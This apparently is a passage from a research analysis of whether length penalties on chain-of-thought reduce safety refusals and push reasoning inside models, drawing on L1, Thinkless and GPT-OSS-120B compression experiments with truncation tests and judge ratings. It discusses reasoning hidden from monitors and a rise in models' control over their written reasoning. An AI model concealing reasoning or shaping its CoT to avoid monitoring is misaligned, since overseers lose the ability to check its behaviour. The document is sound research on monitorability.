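| Method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmful agent tasks completed | Multilingual accuracy | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| "Be concise." in the prompt | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
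| TokenSkip, which removes tokens | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |

With 400 harmful requests, a 10-point drop is about three standard errors even if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. Judged only by the multilingual scores, L1 would have looked like an improvement. The pattern also varied with the starting model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 left refusals almost unchanged but cut recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0 to 34.6 per cent.

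It is doubtful that shorter text caused most of the safety loss. Zeng and colleagues combine score and length in an efficiency measure:

E = (score / starting score)² × (starting length / length)^0.5

For L1 on harmful requests, where the safety score fell, E is 0.81. Since (58.8/68.8)² = 0.73, the length term must be 1.11, which means the CoTs were only about 19 per cent shorter. The same calculation gives CoTs about 41 per cent shorter on the multilingual questions, where the model improved.

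Another method, Thinkless, did badly on both safety and unanswerable questions when applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By the same calculation, its CoTs on the harmful requests were about 40 per cent longer than before. A method can shorten reasoning on maths and lengthen it elsewhere, so researchers need to measure length on the questions used in the test.

L1's drop might come from the penalty or from reinforcement learning on other material, which can weaken a model's training to refuse. Zeng and colleagues compare each model only with its starting point, not with a matching run without a penalty. Prompting with "Be concise." lowered the refusal score by 5.8 points without changing the weights, so asking for brevity may have some effect on its own, though a drop of that size is only just distinguishable from noise.

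Length penalties don't always reduce refusals. In the 2026 repeat of the hint test, the penalised models gave more short, flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation in response to 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. The overall rate of compliance changed only slightly, rising for some models and falling for others. Zeng and colleagues' results are a reason to test safety separately after shortening a model, but they aren't direct evidence about migration, because the benchmarks they come from don't test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning.

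### Compressing GPT-OSS-120B

Bakker and Anwar ran the published experiment closest to a migration test on a large penalised model. They used a length penalty to shorten GPT-OSS-120B's chain of thought on graduate-level science questions, then repaired the model with their reward for chains of thought that its output depends on. The last column gives results after the repair, under the looser of their two limits on how far the model's outputs could change.

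| | Starting model | 100 steps of compression | 200 steps | 200 steps, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median CoT on GPQA, tokens | 681 | 315 | 230 | 311 |
| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, % | 50.4 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, % | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Accuracy on AIME, % | 77.9 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 64.2 |

Bakker and Anwar call the effect on performance slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro but hardly for AIME, where accuracy fell by 19 points. The penalty applied only to science questions that the model had mastered, but the model also wrote less on competition maths, where it still needed the steps. After the repair, it regained about 5 of the 19 points. When the same repair was applied to the 100-step checkpoint, the model regained 11 of 17 points. At least some of the accuracy was therefore lost because the model left out steps that it could still do when it wrote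 more.

One AIME problem shows such a loss. It requires counting the points where a curve meets the axis, excluding the two ends of the interval. The compressed model derived a count of ten solutions per value and applied it to every value in a certain range. For one of those values, two of the crossings fall on or cancel at the excluded ends, leaving only nine. The repaired model checked that case and correctly answered 149, while the compressed model answered 150.

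The result on a multiple-choice question about neural networks is more ambiguous. The compressed model wrote that many of the statements were false and that H was true. The repaired model went through the options one by one and also chose H. The compressed model may have evaluated each option internally, or it may have selected H without evaluating the others. Only a test for the evaluations it didn't write down could show which happened.

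Bakker and Anwar also ran something close to a truncation test. They cut each GPQA-Diamond CoT after every eighth sentence, had the model continue 32 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a stretch consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. With 32 continuations, a stretch that starts with the rate at 50 per cent has to move it by about 30 points to qualify, so the test misses small effects.

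| | Starting model | After 200 steps | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per CoT | 70.8 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| CoTs with a consequential stretch, % | 41.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| Stretches that are consequential, % | 29.0 | 26.4 | 30.7 |

The last row is the most interesting. The starting model's CoTs had about nine stretches each, of which roughly 2.6 were consequential. After compression, three stretches remained, of which about 0.8 were consequential. If compression had removed only idle text, the original 2.6 would make up most of those three. Terser wording could pack two important stretches into one, but that would also raise the percentage of consequential stretches, which fell slightly.

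So compression seems to have removed text that mattered at about the same rate as text that didn't. This would be expected if steps were moving inside the model, but there are other explanations. The model lost 6 points of accuracy on these questions, so some steps had disappeared altogether. A starting model that switches between two answers also produces stretches of text that matter at each switch, and a model that switches less has fewer of them without doing any more work internally. The differences between the starting and compressed models are also small enough to be chance.

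This test is also limited in what it can detect because the model could keep reasoning in writing after each cut, before it answered. If it reached the same answer from the question alone, it may have written the missing steps again. A truncation curve with forced answers would have prevented that. Bakker and Anwar also don't report no-CoT accuracy or results from inserted errors for the compressed checkpoints. They compare these checkpoints with the starting model rather than with a run that had the same reinforcement learning but no length penalty.

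The main measure is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how complete and readable each CoT is. Over 200 steps, it fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro. The decline on GPQA is small given that the CoT lost two thirds of its length there, which suggests that much of the missing text was padding. But a capable judge model can fill in a missing step without flagging it, so the rating could stay high even if some reasoning had moved inside the model being tested.

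The compressed model also followed instructions about what its CoT may contain, such as a ban on certain words, more often than before, with compliance rising from 3.2 to 9.1 per cent. Models break such rules less often in short texts, so Bakker and Anwar adjusted for length using an exponent from earlier work, which lowered the second figure to 6.1 per cent (9.05 × (681/230)^−0.368). If the adjustment is right, the model's control over its CoT roughly doubled. More control could make a model harder to monitor even if it did no more reasoning internally.

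The repair raised the judged quality of the CoTs, and three judge models agreed on the gain to within 0.01 points. It also raised the share of stretches that were consequential, so at least some of the added text mattered. But Bakker and Anwar found that rewarding the model for every CoT token was competitive with their method in this experiment, although it did much worse in their others. Letting the model write more may therefore restore much of what compression had removed.
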